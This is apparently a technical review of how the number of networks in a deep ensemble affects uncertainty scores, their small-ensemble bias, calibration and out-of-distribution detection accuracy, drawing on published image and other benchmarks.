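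Suppose there are two classes, and 2% of all possible networks are certain of class B while the rest are certain of class A. Total entropy is then 0.098 nats, all of it from disagreement. A five-member ensemble with the same total entropy must have an average member entropy of at least 0.065, which leaves at most 0.033 for disagreement. With twenty members, disagreement can reach 0.064. When members are nearly certain, a low disagreement score may therefore partly reflect the size of the ensemble. Christensen and colleagues warn against treating disagreement and average member entropy as independent in this range.

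### Correcting the score with the jackknife

For mutual information, Christensen and colleagues use the jackknife, a correction that the statistician Maurice Quenouille developed in the 1950s. It estimates the bias from the way the score changes when one member is left out. Let $I_{-i}$ be the disagreement of the ensemble without member *i*. The corrected score is

$$I_{\text{JK}}=M\,I_M-\frac{M-1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}I_{-i}.$$

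If the average score with *M* members is $I_\infty-c/M$ for some constant *c*, the average with one member fewer is $I_\infty-c/(M-1)$. Multiplying the first by *M* and the second by *M* − 1 makes both error terms −*c*, so subtracting the second product from the first leaves $I_\infty$. The same procedure turns the plug-in variance, which divides by *M*, into exactly the usual estimator, which divides by *M* − 1. It requires no new networks or predictions.

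The jackknife works well when the members differ moderately. If five members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the plug-in disagreement is 0.050 nats and the jackknife raises it to 0.062. This 24% increase is close to the 25% increase that the variance correction would give for five members.

It fails when the members are certain and divided. Take three members certain of one class and two certain of the other:

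1. The full ensemble averages to (0.6, 0.4), with a disagreement of 0.673.
2. Leaving out one of the three gives an even split, with a disagreement of 0.693. There are three ways to do this.
3. Leaving out one of the two gives a 3–1 split, with a disagreement of 0.562. There are two ways to do this.
4. The average of these five values is 0.641, so the corrected score is 5 × 0.673 − 4 × 0.641, or about 0.802.

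The largest disagreement possible with two classes is ln 2, or 0.693, so no population of networks could have the corrected value. A 4–1 split also gives an impossible value, 0.703. The assumption that the error shrinks smoothly as 1/*M* fails here because removing a single vote changes the entropy so much. When all five members are certain of the same class, the correction leaves the score at zero.

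The jackknife can still improve an average. For the population with 10% dissenters, it raises the mean five-member score from 0.219 to 0.296, much closer to the true 0.325. But each ensemble's corrected score is either 0 or more than double the true value. The correction is therefore more useful for comparing average disagreement across ensemble sizes than for deciding whether to flag a single input.

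*Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) describes another score, which doesn't use the averaged prediction. It averages the KL divergence from each member's prediction to each other member's over all *M*(*M* − 1) ordered pairs. Each pair is a fair sample of two independently trained networks, so this average has no small-ensemble bias. However, it measures a different quantity, and it becomes infinite if one member assigns zero probability to a class that another gives a nonzero probability, as in the three-to-two split. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the ensemble size, from 20 per input with five members to 2,450 with fifty.

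### Does the shortfall show up in trained networks?

In theory, disagreement should nearly double between 2 and 50 members, but *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* reported stable average uncertainty over that range. Its networks, which had one hidden layer of ten units, sorted points with two features into four classes. In other tests on the same task, the networks disagreed very little, so most of their total entropy was average member entropy, which has no bias. If such a small disagreement doubled, the change would be hard to see in the plotted curves.

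The same paper's image results do show the shortfall. On CIFAR-10, disagreement was on average 17% lower in five-member subsets than in the full ten-member ensemble, while average member entropy was almost identical. Under the (*M* − 1)/*M* rule, the difference would be only 11%.

The gap narrowed as the researchers reduced the image resolution. It was 14% at a tenth of the original resolution (about 3 × 3 pixels) and 12% at a twentieth, where the average member entropy was about fifteen times higher than on the original images. This fits the mathematics. When all members make uncertain predictions, those predictions are similar and spread out, so the simple rule holds. On clear images, more of the disagreement probably comes from a few members whose confident predictions differ from the rest. Ensembles trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) followed the same pattern, with gaps of 15% at full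 resolution and 11% at a twentieth. The paper describes its results as robust to ensemble size, which is reasonable for total entropy but less so for disagreement.

Christensen and colleagues tested ensemble size more directly, also on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They treated the last three classes of each dataset as out-of-distribution and used EfficientNets, a family of image networks of different sizes. As they added members to an ensemble of the smallest network, which has 4 million parameters, uncorrected disagreement rose. After the jackknife correction, average disagreement was mostly flat, except in ensembles with fewer members than classes, where the ln *M* ceiling still limited the score. Most of the rise had therefore been bias.

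Larger ensembles detected the excluded classes better, but removing the bias can't be the only reason, because average member entropy also became a better detector and has no such bias. Steadier scores and better averaging probably account for at least part of the gain.

The researchers then increased the size of the networks, up to 41 million parameters, using both deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Accuracy and detection improved, while average member entropy and disagreement fell. Disagreement fell faster, to about 20% of total entropy in the largest networks, and average member entropy often detected the excluded classes better than disagreement did. Larger networks make more confident predictions, so more of their inputs lie in the range where a small ensemble can't produce much disagreement. Christensen and colleagues present this as one of the causes of the decline. *(Implicit)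 Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) proposes another, that large networks already do some averaging internally.

### When the bias matters

When the score is the variance of a single output, the bias shrinks every score by the same factor at a fixed ensemble size. This doesn't affect the AUROC, which, as *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* points out, depends only on the order of the scores.

Small ensembles understate mutual information by different amounts on different inputs, which can change how the inputs rank. The input on which 10% of networks confidently dissent has a true disagreement of 0.325. A second input, on which half the networks predict (0.85, 0.15) and half predict (0.15, 0.85), has a true disagreement of 0.270. With five members, both inputs score 0.219 on average. With three, the order reverses, as the first averages 0.172 and the second 0.182. An ensemble that small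 tends to miss inputs on which few networks dissent, even if those few are certain.

Thresholds are more sensitive because they depend on the score's actual value. If an input's true variance is 10% above a threshold, its plug-in variance is on average 12% below the threshold with five members and 4.5% above it with twenty. Dividing by *M* − 1 corrects the average, but the engineer still has to reset the threshold whenever the ensemble size changes, because the random error changes too. For example, if all familiar inputs have the same true variance and outputs are Gaussian, a threshold on the corrected variance that passes 95% of these inputs with five members passes more than 99.9% with twenty.

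Converting disagreement into a predicted error can introduce a bias in the opposite direction. *Uncertainty estimation for molecular dynamics and sampling* (2020) multiplies the spread of several models by a constant α, fitted so that the spread matches the errors on held-out data. The fit divides each squared error by the variance for that input, so inputs whose variance happens to come out very small have too much influence. For Gaussian outputs, even the corrected variance *s*² gives

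$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{s^2}\right]=\frac{M-1}{M-3}\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma^2},$$

which is three times too high with four members, twice too high with five, and infinite with three. As a result, the fitted constant is about twice as large as it should be with four members. If $\alpha_M$ is the constant fitted with *M* members, the correction is

$$\alpha^2=\frac{M-3}{M-1}\,\alpha_M^2-\frac1M .$$

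In a test on water, this brought the four-member constant within 10% of its large-ensemble value. The paper still recommends at least six members when later calculations combine the models' outputs nonlinearly, because similar biases can reappear there.

The bias also distorts comparisons between ensembles of different sizes. A ten-member ensemble of one design will tend to show more disagreement than a five-member ensemble of another, even if their populations of networks are equally varied. Climate researchers face a related problem. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) compared AI climate models that had five simulations each with conventional models that had 10 to 21. The researchers measured how much the models' averages differed from one another. Small samples inflate this quantity because noise in each average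 adds to the apparent differences. To equalize the noise, they repeatedly drew five simulations from each conventional model. For deep ensembles, one can similarly average the larger ensemble's disagreement over its five-member subsets before comparing it with the smaller one, which requires no further training.

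## What happens to detection accuracy as models are added?

Detection usually improves as an ensemble grows, but most of the improvement comes from the first few members. In published tests, going from one network to five has raised AUROC by 0.003 to 0.054, while going from ten to twenty has usually raised it by less than 0.01. In some tests AUROC stays flat, and in a few it falls. An AUROC increase of 0.01, or one point, means that the ensemble correctly ranks one more in every hundred pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs.

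### Five, ten and twenty members on CIFAR-10

In March 2026, *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* compared five ensemble methods at three sizes. The researchers trained ResNet-18 image networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on five unfamiliar datasets: house numbers (SVHN), scenes (Places365), clothing (FMNIST), and objects (CIFAR-100 and ImageNet).

All five methods use a credal set, which is a set of class distributions that count as plausible for one input. The simplest of them, the credal wrapper, builds this set from an ordinary deep ensemble in three steps:

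1. For each class, take the lowest and highest probability that any member gives it.
2. Collect every distribution whose class probabilities all lie within those ranges.
3. Find the highest and the lowest entropy in that collection. The novelty score is the difference between them.

Suppose five members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.99. The entropies range from 0.056 to 0.325 nats, and the score is the difference, 0.269. If a sixth member gives 0.70, the score rises to 0.555. Adding a member never narrows the range of probabilities, so each input's score rises or stays the same as the ensemble grows. The AUROC improves only if the scores of unfamiliar inputs move further above those of familiar inputs.

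This score depends on the most extreme members, so it is very sensitive to rare disagreement. On a two-class problem, one member that disagrees with complete certainty is enough to give the maximum score, and a larger ensemble is more likely to include such a member.

On SVHN, the credal wrapper's AUROC was 0.943 with five members, 0.953 with ten and 0.957 with twenty. Averaged over all five datasets, it was 0.914, 0.922 and 0.926. This average rose by 0.0016 per added member between five and ten members, and by 0.0004 between ten and twenty.

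These averages are close to what a simple rule would give. If the AUROC falls short of its limit by an amount proportional to 1/*M*,

$$\text{AUROC}_M \approx \text{AUROC}_\infty - \frac{c}{M},$$

then going from five members to ten gains *c*/10, going from ten to twenty gains *c*/20, and all further members together gain another *c*/20. The measured gains were 0.0080 and 0.0042, so the rule puts the limit at about 0.930. Three sizes are too few to confirm the rule, but it gives a rough idea of how little an ensemble of hundreds might add here.

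The credal Bayesian network improved much faster. Its members are Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution over each weight instead of a single value. Its AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.843 to 0.880 and then to 0.907, and its average over the five datasets still rose by almost three points between ten and twenty members. But with twenty members it detected SVHN images less well than the credal wrapper did with five. Its individual networks were also less accurate, at about 87% on CIFAR-10 against 94% for the wrapper's. This may explain the faster improvement, since weaker networks probably left more errors for the other members to correct.

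The other three methods were closer to the credal wrapper. Credal ensembling, which also uses ordinary deep ensembles, averaged 0.908 with five members and 0.924 with twenty. The credal interval network, whose members predict a range for each probability, rose from 0.912 to 0.922, but on SVHN it gained less than a point between five and ten members and nothing after that. The relative-likelihood method, which stops training some members early to make them more varied, scored 0.917 on SVHN with five members and with twenty.

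The comparison starts at five members, so it doesn't show the steepest part of the curve. The credal wrapper can't provide a one-network baseline because, with one member, the lowest and highest probabilities are equal and every input scores zero.

### An earlier test with a one-network baseline

Fathullah and Gales (2022) did measure that first step in *Self-Distribution Distillation*. They trained DenseNets, compact image networks with 0.8 million parameters, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Disagreement among five members detected unfamiliar images less well than they expected. They suspected that five members were too few to measure disagreement, so they repeated the tests with ten and twenty.

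One of the unfamiliar datasets was LSUN, a set of scene photographs shrunk to the size of CIFAR images. Total entropy had an AUROC of 0.798 with one network, 0.829 with five, 0.839 with ten and 0.840 with twenty. Each added network raised AUROC by an average of 0.0078 between one and five networks, 0.0020 between five and ten, and 0.0001 between ten and twenty.

Disagreement gained more at the larger sizes, with its AUROC rising from 0.792 with five members to 0.803 with ten and 0.809 with twenty. But with twenty members it was still two points below what total entropy reached with five, and by the 1/*M* rule its limit is only about 0.815. Average member entropy was the best of the three, at 0.834, 0.848 and 0.851 for the same sizes. Fathullah and Gales concluded that ensemble size was not the reason disagreement did worse.

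Suppose that all unfamiliar images had the same true variance, all familiar images shared a smaller one, and sampling noise caused every wrong ranking. Under the chi-squared law, an AUROC of 0.792 with five members would then correspond to a variance ratio of about 2.4, and the AUROC should rise to about 0.90 with ten members and 0.97 with twenty. Mutual information over 100 classes is less noisy than a single variance, but the predicted rise would be similar because a smaller ratio would then give the same five-member AUROC. The measured rise was less than two points, so most of the wrong rankings probably came from familiar images that really did cause more disagreement, not from sampling noise.

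On SVHN, the first step was larger and the later ones slightly reduced accuracy. The AUROC for total entropy rose from 0.818 with one network to 0.872 with five, then fell to 0.870 and 0.866 as more were added. The AUROC for disagreement went from 0.850 with five networks to 0.839 and then 0.841. Averaging more members can raise the total entropy of familiar images as well as unfamiliar ones, and the AUROC falls if the familiar ones gain more. The results aren't enough to tell this effect from chance.

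The gain from using five models instead of one depended on the network design. Across LSUN, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet (the researchers both shrank and cropped the LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images), five DenseNets improved the AUROC of total entropy by 3.1 to 5.4 points over one. When Fathullah and Gales repeated this comparison with a much larger WideResNet, the improvement was only 0.3 to 2.2 points. They didn't test more than five WideResNets, so it is unclear whether adding members would have brought the larger design's improvement up to that of the DenseNets.

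Changing how the members were trained had a bigger effect than adding members. In Fathullah and Gales's training method, each network makes several predictions with random noise applied before its last layer, and also learns to predict how those predictions vary. Five networks trained this way had a total-entropy AUROC of 0.848 on resized LSUN and 0.899 on SVHN, both higher than for twenty ordinary networks.

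### More samples from the same network

Fathullah and Gales also varied the number of samples in Monte Carlo dropout, and detection accuracy barely changed. On resized LSUN, total entropy had an AUROC of 0.783 with five samples, 0.783 with ten and 0.784 with twenty, all below the 0.798 from one ordinary prediction by a single network. On SVHN, the AUROCs were 0.816, 0.815 and 0.815.

Disagreement among the dropout samples sometimes became a worse detector as more samples were added. On randomly cropped LSUN images, its AUROC fell from 0.630 with five samples to 0.609 with twenty, while a deep ensemble's rose from 0.804 to 0.820. On shrunken Tiny ImageNet images, the dropout AUROC rose, but only from 0.766 to 0.779.

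Extra dropout samples give a more precise estimate of how one trained network's output varies when random units are turned off, but they don't show what a network trained from a different starting point would have predicted. Detection depends on that difference between networks, so measuring the variation within one network more precisely won't help much. Finding no gain beyond five dropout samples is therefore weak evidence of how many separately trained networks an ensemble needs.

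### Small gains on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, tested ensembles as a baseline for a single-network method. They trained ensembles of two to ten networks on CIFAR-100 and used entropy as the score. On LSUN, the AUROC rose from 0.851 with two members to 0.865 with five and 0.871 with seven, and stayed there with ten. On SVHN, it was between 0.823 and 0.829 at every size. They concluded that going beyond five members gave almost no gain.

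Adding members did make the AUROC steadier. On a third dataset, Smooth, it was 0.837 with two members and with five, but the reported uncertainty shrank from ±0.065 to ±0.012. On SVHN, the uncertainty shrank from ±0.013 with two members to ±0.005 with ten. A larger ensemble's AUROC can therefore be more predictable even when it is no higher on average. These figures describe the AUROC of a whole test, however, and the scores of individual images may still have varied a lot.

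The researchers also trained up to nine networks on ImageNet. The AUROC for detecting ImageNet-R images rose from 0.847 with two members to 0.858 with five and 0.861 with nine. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, so it is closer to shifted data than to images with no correct class.

ImageNet-O contains images chosen because a trained ResNet had classified them confidently. On this dataset, an ensemble of two models had an AUROC of 0.498, which is about chance. Each added model helped a little, but an ensemble of nine still reached only 0.526, which makes it almost useless as a detector.

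On ImageNet-O, switching to a different score helped more than adding networks. The standard ensemble had an AUROC of 0.519 with entropy and 0.591 with mutual information, a gain of 7.2 points without extra training. Adding seven members had raised it by only 2.8 points. But on ImageNet-R, the same switch lowered AUROC by 8.3 points, from 0.844 to 0.761. An engineer who doesn't know which kind of unfamiliar input to expect therefore can't tell which score to choose.

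### Experiments that measured something else

Landgraf, Hillemann and colleagues (2024) varied the ensemble size from 2 to 20 in *A Comparative Study on Multi-task Uncertainty Quantification*, using networks that label each pixel of a street scene and estimate its distance. They found no significant improvement in the uncertainty estimates after 12 members and recommended just over ten as a reasonable compromise.

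Two probabilities measured the quality of the uncertainty estimates: that a pixel's prediction is right if its uncertainty is low, and that its uncertainty is high if the prediction is wrong. For labelling, an ensemble of ten networks scored 0.917 and 0.609, compared with 0.913 and 0.592 for a single network. The total gain from one network to ten was therefore small by these measures.

The experiment also provides little evidence about novelty detection, because it concerns mistakes on familiar street scenes. Landgraf and colleagues classified pixels as certain or uncertain by comparing each one's uncertainty with the average for its image. If an entire image were unfamiliar and every pixel's uncertainty doubled, the average would double too, and the same pixels would still count as certain. The finding about 12 members might therefore not apply to recognising that a whole image is unfamiliar,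 even if it holds for locating errors within an image.

Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, used a much larger pool of networks, training 30 for each combination of dataset and network design. The datasets covered small photographs, film reviews and molecules. From each pool, they drew 30 random ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members. They mainly wanted to know whether adding variation around each trained network helps, for example by sampling slightly different weights for its last layer.

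With few members, this extra variation usually improved both prediction and detection. With ten or more, the ordinary ensembles predicted familiar data better, and the modified ones kept only a very small lead in detection. The best detection method also depended on the dataset and the design. Jordahn and colleagues show AUROC only in plots against prediction quality, so the gain from each added member is hard to work out from their results.

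*MARVEL* (2026) reports a sharper peak. It combines several "experts" to classify medical images when some diseases are rare. On all three of its datasets, AUROC rose as the number of experts increased to three. On skin lesions, it went from about 0.80 with one expert to 0.88 with three. Adding a fourth lowered AUROC by about 0.02 to 0.05 across the datasets. The design is specialised, so the peak at three may not apply to ordinary deep ensembles.

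### The curves side by side

The table gives AUROC by ensemble size, followed by the gain in points for each added member. Entries marked with an asterisk are for nine members instead of ten. For Monte Carlo dropout, size is the number of samples from one network.

| Test and score | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Gain per member, 5 to 10 | Gain per member, 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*: CIFAR-10 against SVHN, credal wrapper | – | – | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.957 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
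| Same test, credal Bayesian network | – | – | 0.843 | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Fathullah and Gales: CIFAR-100 against resized LSUN, total entropy | 0.798 | – | 0.829 | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Same test, disagreement | – | – | 0.792 | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Same test, total entropy from Monte Carlo dropout | – | – | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.784 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Fathullah and Gales: CIFAR-100 against SVHN, total entropy | 0.818 | – | 0.872 | 0.870 | 0.866 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
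| Same test, disagreement | – | – | 0.850 | 0.839 | 0.841 | −0.22 | 0.02 |
| Kotelevskii and colleagues: CIFAR-100 against LSUN, entropy | – | 0.851 | 0.865 | 0.871 | – | 0.12 | – |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN, entropy | – | 0.823 | 0.829 | 0.826 | – | −0.06 | – |
| ImageNet against ImageNet-O, entropy | – | 0.498 | 0.519 | 0.526* | – | 0.18 | – |
| ImageNet against ImageNet-R, entropy | – | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.861* | – | 0.08 | – |

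For ordinary deep ensembles, no test in the table gains more than about 0.2 points per added member after the fifth, or about 0.1 points after the tenth. The differences between rows are much larger. Two research groups tested five-member ensembles on CIFAR-100 against SVHN using entropy, and their results differ by more than four points. Going from five members to ten changed each group's result by less than one point.

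Christensen and colleagues also found that larger ensembles were better at detecting excluded classes, so the upward trend isn't limited to images from a separate dataset. But most of the evidence comes from small photographs. Many tests use CIFAR networks and house numbers, and *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses CIFAR-10 with the same five unfamiliar datasets as the March 2026 comparison. Their agreement doesn't show that ten members are enough for medical records or engineering simulations.

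### Which differences are larger than the noise?

Many of the gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. Fathullah and Gales give no error ranges for their deep ensembles, but they report how much the results of five single networks varied. On SVHN, the total-entropy AUROC of a single network had a standard deviation of about 3 points. If averaging *M* networks divides this by √*M*, the standard deviation is still about 1.3 points with five members and 0.7 with twenty. The 0.6-point fall in AUROC from five members to twenty is therefore no reason to prefer the smaller ensemble.

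The choice of test images also adds some noise. With 10,000 familiar and 10,000 unfamiliar images, as in the LSUN test, an AUROC of 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.3 points from this source alone. Using the same images for every ensemble cancels part of this noise, but a gain of 0.1 points from ten extra networks is still too small to take seriously.

The March 2026 comparison gives ranges. The credal wrapper scored 0.943 ± 0.006, 0.953 ± 0.004 and 0.957 ± 0.003 on SVHN, so the last gain is about as large as the variation. On the other four datasets, each increase in ensemble size raised the score by 0.004 to 0.009 and the ranges were at most ±0.001, which makes a real improvement much more likely. The relative-likelihood method's scores on SVHN varied by at least ±0.010, more than they changed with ensemble size.

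Such ranges are rough when they come from a few runs. The comparison used three runs to time its methods. If it also used three for the AUROC, the chi-squared law applies to those runs as it does to ensemble members, and the estimated variance has a standard error of 100%.

Drawing many ensembles from one pool, as Jordahn and colleagues did, gives a better estimate of the average at each size but understates the variation between large ensembles. Two random sets of 20 networks from a pool of 30 share about 13 members. For a quantity that averages over members, the standard deviation between such sets is about 42% smaller than between ensembles trained from scratch, compared with about 9% smaller for sets of five. Results can therefore appear to stabilize with fewer models than they actually need.

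Kotelevskii and colleagues give no ranges for ImageNet, but two of their tables suggest that the ranges may not be negligible. One table gives an AUROC of 0.858 for five members on ImageNet-R, and another gives 0.844 for what appears to be the same ensemble and score. That difference is as large as the gain from two members to nine. The ten-member ensembles that Saran and colleagues trained on RNA varied more, by five points between random seeds.

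None of these tables by ensemble size reports the false-positive rate at 95% detection or measures repeatability, so either could improve as models are added even if AUROC stays flat.

Researchers sometimes use results about prediction to justify an ensemble size for detection. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) used four-member ensembles in a comparison that includes detecting house numbers, because of limited computing resources. It notes that Ovadia and colleagues reported diminishing returns beyond five members, but that finding was about prediction. Adding members can improve prediction without improving detection. When Fathullah and Gales increased their ensembles from five to twenty members, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 79.3% to 80.3%, but detection of house numbers did not improve.

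### Larger ensembles can become underconfident

Calibration can also get worse as an ensemble grows. When a well-calibrated classifier's highest probability is 0.8, for example, it is right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

In Fathullah and Gales's experiment, a single DenseNet was overconfident, with a calibration error of 11.95%. An ensemble of five reduced the error to 1.44%, but it rose to 1.91% with ten members and 2.19% with twenty because the averaged predictions had become underconfident.

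Averaging lowers confidence whenever the members favour different classes. Suppose that 90% of possible networks give class A a probability of 0.95, and the other 10% give class B a probability of 0.95. Each network has a confidence of 0.95, but a large ensemble's average gives class A about 0.86. If class A is correct on 95% of such inputs, the large ensemble is underconfident.

How adding networks affects calibration depends on the data. In one set of Jordahn and colleagues' tests, the calibration error on CIFAR-10 fell from 2.3% with one network to 0.5% with five, and stayed there with ten and twenty. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 8.2% with one network to 1.9% with five, then rose to 2.5% with ten and 2.8% with twenty. For predictions of molecular energies, the typical error fell by 38% between one network and twenty, but the calibration error rose from 0.051 to 0.134.

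Poor calibration doesn't necessarily harm detection. The five networks that Fathullah and Gales trained with their own method had a calibration error of 5.48%, almost four times that of five ordinary networks, but still detected unfamiliar images better in most tests.

Underconfidence does matter for an alarm with a fixed threshold. In the example with classes A and B, suppose the alarm goes off when the highest averaged probability is below 0.90. On this input, a single network never triggers it, an ensemble of five triggers it 41% of the time, an ensemble of twenty 61% of the time, and a very large ensemble always. If the input is familiar, these are false alarms caused by adding members. Fathullah and Gales note that rescaling the predictions after training easily reduces the calibration error, but the engineer would have to repeat this for each new ensemble size.

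## Why does detection stop improving well short of perfect?

Adding members removes only the error due to which networks an ensemble happens to contain. As the ensemble grows, each input's score approaches the value an infinite ensemble would give. If that value is higher for many familiar inputs than for many unfamiliar ones, even an infinite ensemble will rank those pairs wrongly.

A simple model shows how this produces a plateau. Average member entropy is a mean over members, so its sampling variance on one input is *e*²/*M*, where *e* is the standard deviation between single networks. Suppose that the fixed values follow a Gaussian distribution in each group, with standard deviation τ, and that unfamiliar inputs score Δ higher on average. If the sampling noise is also Gaussian and independent between inputs,

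$$\text{AUROC}_M=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\,(\tau^2+e^2/M)}}\right).$$

As *M* grows, *e*²/*M* shrinks towards zero but τ² stays the same. With Δ = 1.5τ and *e* = τ, the AUROC is 0.773 with one network, 0.834 with five, 0.844 with ten and 0.850 with twenty. Adding more networks cannot raise it above 0.856. Reaching 0.95 would take a Δ of at least 2.3τ, which would require changing the score, the networks or the training data.

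### Errors that all members share

The fixed values can overlap because members are wrong together. Suppose that a regression network should output *y* for some input, and that the networks training could produce have mean output μ and variance σ². The expected squared error of an *M*-member average is

$$(\mu-y)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{M}.$$

Adding members shrinks only the second term. Disagreement between members estimates σ², so it does not measure the first term. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* warns that members with highly correlated solutions produce narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

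Hidayat's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2026), shows how such shared mistakes can depend on the training data. Hidayat placed black silhouettes of handwritten digits on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each digit had its own set of backgrounds, so a network could learn to identify the digit from the background alone. For the test, Hidayat paired the backgrounds with different digits, which made this shortcut misleading.

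The benefit of using eight networks instead of one depended on how many backgrounds each digit had. With four backgrounds per digit, accuracy rose only from 37.5% to 42.1%. With eight backgrounds, it rose from 71.3% to 88.4%, a gain of 17.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 26.8). With 32 or more, a single network was already over 91% accurate, which left little to gain.

When each digit had only one or two backgrounds, the networks almost always predicted the digit that went with the background in training. They all made the same mistake, so averaging couldn't correct it. With eight backgrounds per digit, the link between background and digit was harder to learn, and its influence varied between training runs. Averaging eight networks then reduced the share of predictions that followed the background to 16.3%, from 26.9% with one network.

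A majority vote illustrates why the gain peaks in the middle. Adding members makes the outcome more predictable, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose that each network independently chooses either the true digit or the background's digit. If 70% of possible networks choose correctly on a given image, a five-member majority is right 84% of the time and an infinite ensemble is right 100% of the time. If only 40% choose correctly, those figures fall to 32% and 0%.

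The gain also depended on the training method. Hidayat's main networks minimised squared error. With cross-entropy, which is more common for classifiers, the largest gain was 5.3 points, at 16 backgrounds per digit. When the test used photographs that had never appeared in training, the largest gain was 21.9 points, at four backgrounds.

Hidayat measured classification accuracy, not novelty scores. But if every member confidently predicts the same class from an image's background, disagreement will be close to zero and total entropy will be low, so neither score will flag the image. An ensemble is more likely to flag an image when only some of its members rely on the background.

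The design of the networks can also make them agree. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines networks that make predictions about connected points, such as sensors on a road network. It finds that separately trained members converge to very similar predictions, and links this to smoothing, in which each point's features blend with those of its neighbours. On shifted data, the members still largely agreed even as their errors grew. The ensemble improved the negative log-likelihood by less than 3%.

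Training ensemble members to differ more may not help. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) studied networks that predict the next piece of a text. It calls the part of the error that averaging removes "visible", because it appears as disagreement between members, and the part that remains "invisible". Adding a training term that rewarded differences between members increased disagreement in networks of every size, but it also made the individual members worse, which largely cancelled the benefit to the ensemble's predictions.

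In the small language models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained themselves, varying the data order as well as the starting weights increased disagreement by only about 4% on average.

### When disagreement misses what the members detect

An ensemble's members can also respond sensibly to an unfamiliar input without disagreeing. In an informal note, Andreas Kirsch (2021) considered what would happen if the members became better at recognising such inputs. Ideally, each member would give every class the same probability. Total entropy would then be at its maximum, ln *K* for *K* classes, but disagreement would be zero. Kirsch noted that this could happen when researchers include out-of-distribution examples in training, as many detection methods do.

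The ImageNet experiment by Xia and Bouganis shows a weaker version of this effect, because their five networks were often individually unsure about unfamiliar photographs. Disagreement did especially badly on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, where its false-positive rate at 95% detection was 90%, compared with 59% for single-network entropy and 52% for average member entropy.

Disagreement could still help detection if it added information to average member entropy. Xia and Bouganis tested this by comparing disagreement on familiar and unfamiliar images with the same average member entropy. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of textures, they had slightly more disagreement. On two other datasets, disagreement differed little, and adding it to average member entropy made detection worse.

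Disagreement also varied much less between images than average member entropy did. Total entropy is the sum of the two, so it mostly followed average member entropy. This explains why total entropy and average member entropy detected unfamiliar images about equally well.

Although disagreement contributes so little, five networks still detect unfamiliar images better than one. To explain this, Xia and Bouganis suggest treating each network as a separate detector. One network may give a low score to an unfamiliar image that the others score highly, and averaging reduces the effect of its mistake. If the scores are converted to probabilities that an image is unfamiliar, the logarithmic loss of the averaged probability is never higher than the members' average loss. This is true even if the averaged score doesn't measure disagreement. However, it only compares the ensemble with its average member,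 so detection can still be poor, for example when every member gives an unfamiliar image a low score.

This explanation suggests averaging a better score. Xia and Bouganis tried Energy, which uses a network's raw outputs $v_k$ before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$U=-\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{v_k}.$$

Large raw outputs give low Energy, which indicates a familiar input. The softmax discards part of this information, because adding the same amount to every raw output changes Energy but not the probabilities.

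| Score | Networks | Mean AUROC | Mean false-positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 0.860 | 62% |
| Total entropy | 5 | 0.882 | 58% |
| Energy | 1 | 0.886 | 48% |
| Average Energy | 5 | 0.902 | 43% |

A single network with Energy did slightly better, averaged over the nine unfamiliar datasets, than five networks with total entropy. But on images from classes similar to those in the training data, averaging Energy over five networks gave an AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.797 for total entropy, and none of the ensemble scores reached 0.80. Changing the score can therefore raise the limit on detection for some data without helping much on the hardest cases.

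### Disagreement shrinks in larger networks

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks with two hidden layers, varying layer width and the number of training examples. On handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less when the amount of data stayed the same. One might expect the opposite, because a larger network can fit the same training data in more ways.

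On CIFAR-10, Fellaji and Pennerath found that disagreement was low when large networks had few training images, where they expected it to be highest. They called this region the "epistemic uncertainty hole". Monte Carlo dropout produced a similar hole. In a separate test with ten ResNet-18 networks, disagreement rose as the training set grew to about a thousand images, although it should have fallen.

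The larger networks had learned the task, even though their disagreement was low. They were more accurate than smaller ones trained on the same data, so an engineer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

Fellaji and Pennerath also tested whether disagreement could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. Detection worked well for large networks trained on many images. For large networks trained on few images, AUROC fell below 0.5, which means that house numbers usually had lower scores than CIFAR-10 images. The same happened with small networks trained on many images, and they couldn't explain why. If the fixed values that scores approach as the ensemble grows are in the wrong order, adding members will tend to make the detector more consistently wrong.

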